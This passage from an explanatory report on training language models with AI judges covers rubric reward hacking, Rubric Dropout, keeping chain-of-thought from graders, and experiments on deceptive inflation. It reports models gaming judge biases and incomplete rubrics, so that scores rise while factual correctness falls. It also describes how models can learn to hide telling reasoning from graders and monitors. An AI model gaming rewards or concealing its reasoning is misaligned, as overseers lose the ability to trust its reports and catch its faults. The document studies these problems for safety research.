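where x is the prompt, y the response, R the rubric and r_true the real quality of the response. B is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. If the noise averages zero, training gains nothing lasting from it. But a model can raise its average score by producing more of whatever increases B. This B corresponds to the difference between overestimation and underestimation in Lang and colleagues' theory. It can be large even if the judge has the full context.

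In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models against one AI judge and assessed the results with three leading judges from other model families. They distinguished two ways the reward can go wrong. The training judge may mark a criterion as met when the other judges disagree, or the rubric may leave out something important.

Using a stronger training judge greatly reduced the first problem but did not eliminate it. It could not solve the second, because a judge can apply an incomplete rubric perfectly and still reward a worse response. When the rubric left out important faults, even strong judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present, but had declined in factual correctness,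 conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked this process during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family scored the same responses to tasks unlike those used in training. The training judge's score kept rising, while the stronger judge's score rose and then fell. The training judge also credited a growing number of criteria too generously. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop when the stronger judge's score peaked. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks.

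In both studies, AI judges also assessed real quality, so the apparent decline could partly reflect their biases. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its test cannot rule out that a stronger judge's errors change as the trained model changes. The fall in factual correctness would be easier to confirm with human experts who had the sources.

A faulty reference answer could cause similar problems. A model trained on the verdicts of the misled judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study would probably learn the mistake in the reference. If the reference were incomplete, training would discourage correct answers that it omits.

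Researchers have proposed two remedies for weak rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* leaves a random selection of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that the model does not keep optimising for the same list. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The method withholds a little context from the grader on purpose, because what the grader rewards shapes what the model learns.

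### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI advised against showing this reasoning to automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

If a grader gives higher scores to reasoning that looks careful, training makes such reasoning more common, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can also learn to leave out thoughts that would lower its score. Either change makes the reasoning less useful to anyone who later reads it to look for problems.

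Developers have a strong interest in keeping a model's reasoning informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and before deployment.

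The same finding shows that a grader loses useful information when it can't see a model's reasoning. If one model calculates a number and another guesses it correctly, the grader has to reward both equally, so training reinforces guessing along with calculation. When grading an agent's work, it also has to recognise a forbidden shortcut from the results alone, even if the model described the shortcut plainly in its reasoning.

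Developers can limit this drawback by having a grader that cannot see the model's reasoning set the reward, and a separate monitor that can see it look for misconduct. OpenAI's guidelines describe a monitor that can alert a person and pause a training run. The separation works only if the monitor's alarms do not become part of the reward. If developers subtracted points for every alarm, training would again favor reasoning that does not trigger the monitor. Even with a strict separation, training on the answers may change the reasoning somewhat, since the same parameters produce both.

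Adding the white lines made deception harder for the robot hand because the robot could not move them. A model, by contrast, writes its own reasoning, and training can change that reasoning. Source documents and a tamper-proof record of tool calls are therefore safer to show a grader than the model's own account of its work, since the model cannot rewrite them to please the grader.

OpenAI's advice is a precaution based on this argument, not on comparing graders with and without the reasoning. A developer who follows it accepts a less informed grader to have a more useful monitor later.

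### Which experiments test deceptive inflation

Lang and colleagues predicted that training on the judgments of a grader with a partial view could select a policy that looks better than a reference policy because the grader overestimates it more. Testing this requires training a policy on such judgments and measuring both how good it looks to the grader and how good it is.

| Experiment | What the grader lacked | What changed | Measure of real quality |
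|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Depth | The trained policy | No figures |
| Revision loops | The instruction or source | Single answers | Automatic checks |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | All but two simple tests | The model's parameters | All the tests |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Time, and probably the story during training | The model's parameters | Known correct answers |
| Rubric training | Criteria missing from the rubric | The model's parameters | Other AI judges |

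The programming experiment comes closest. A correct program passes every test, including the two simple ones, so the training reward never underestimates a program. The identity from Lang and colleagues' proof then reduces to

J_obs = J + E⁺.

If training raises this reward without making more programs correct, the entire gain is overestimation. This meets the definition of deceptive inflation when the model before training is the reference. Overjustification cannot occur here because the grader has no underestimation to correct. People's verdicts moved in the direction the theory predicts for the reward, even though the reward only imitated how they test.

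In the story task, raters had the evidence but not enough time to use all of it. Lang and colleagues treat Wen and colleagues' results as evidence consistent with deceptive inflation. But the experiment does not show how much of the change came from missing evidence, because Wen and colleagues never trained a model on ratings from people who had both the story and enough time to read it.

The revision loops only resemble the prediction, because they changed no parameters and the researchers did not report whether the blind judge rated the revised answers higher. Much of the harm also came from complaints about correct work. Spoiling a correct answer to remove an unfounded doubt is closer to overjustification, although the model broke many of the constraints by accident, not to satisfy a complaint.

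Experiments that train models on rubric scores show the expected gap between apparent and real quality, but they varied the judge's strength and the rubric's content, not the judge's access to a source. A direct test for AI judges would train two copies of one model, the first on scores from a judge without the source and the second on scores from the same judge with it. Checking both copies' answers against known correct ones would show how much damage the missing source does in training, and how much damage remains when the judge has the source.
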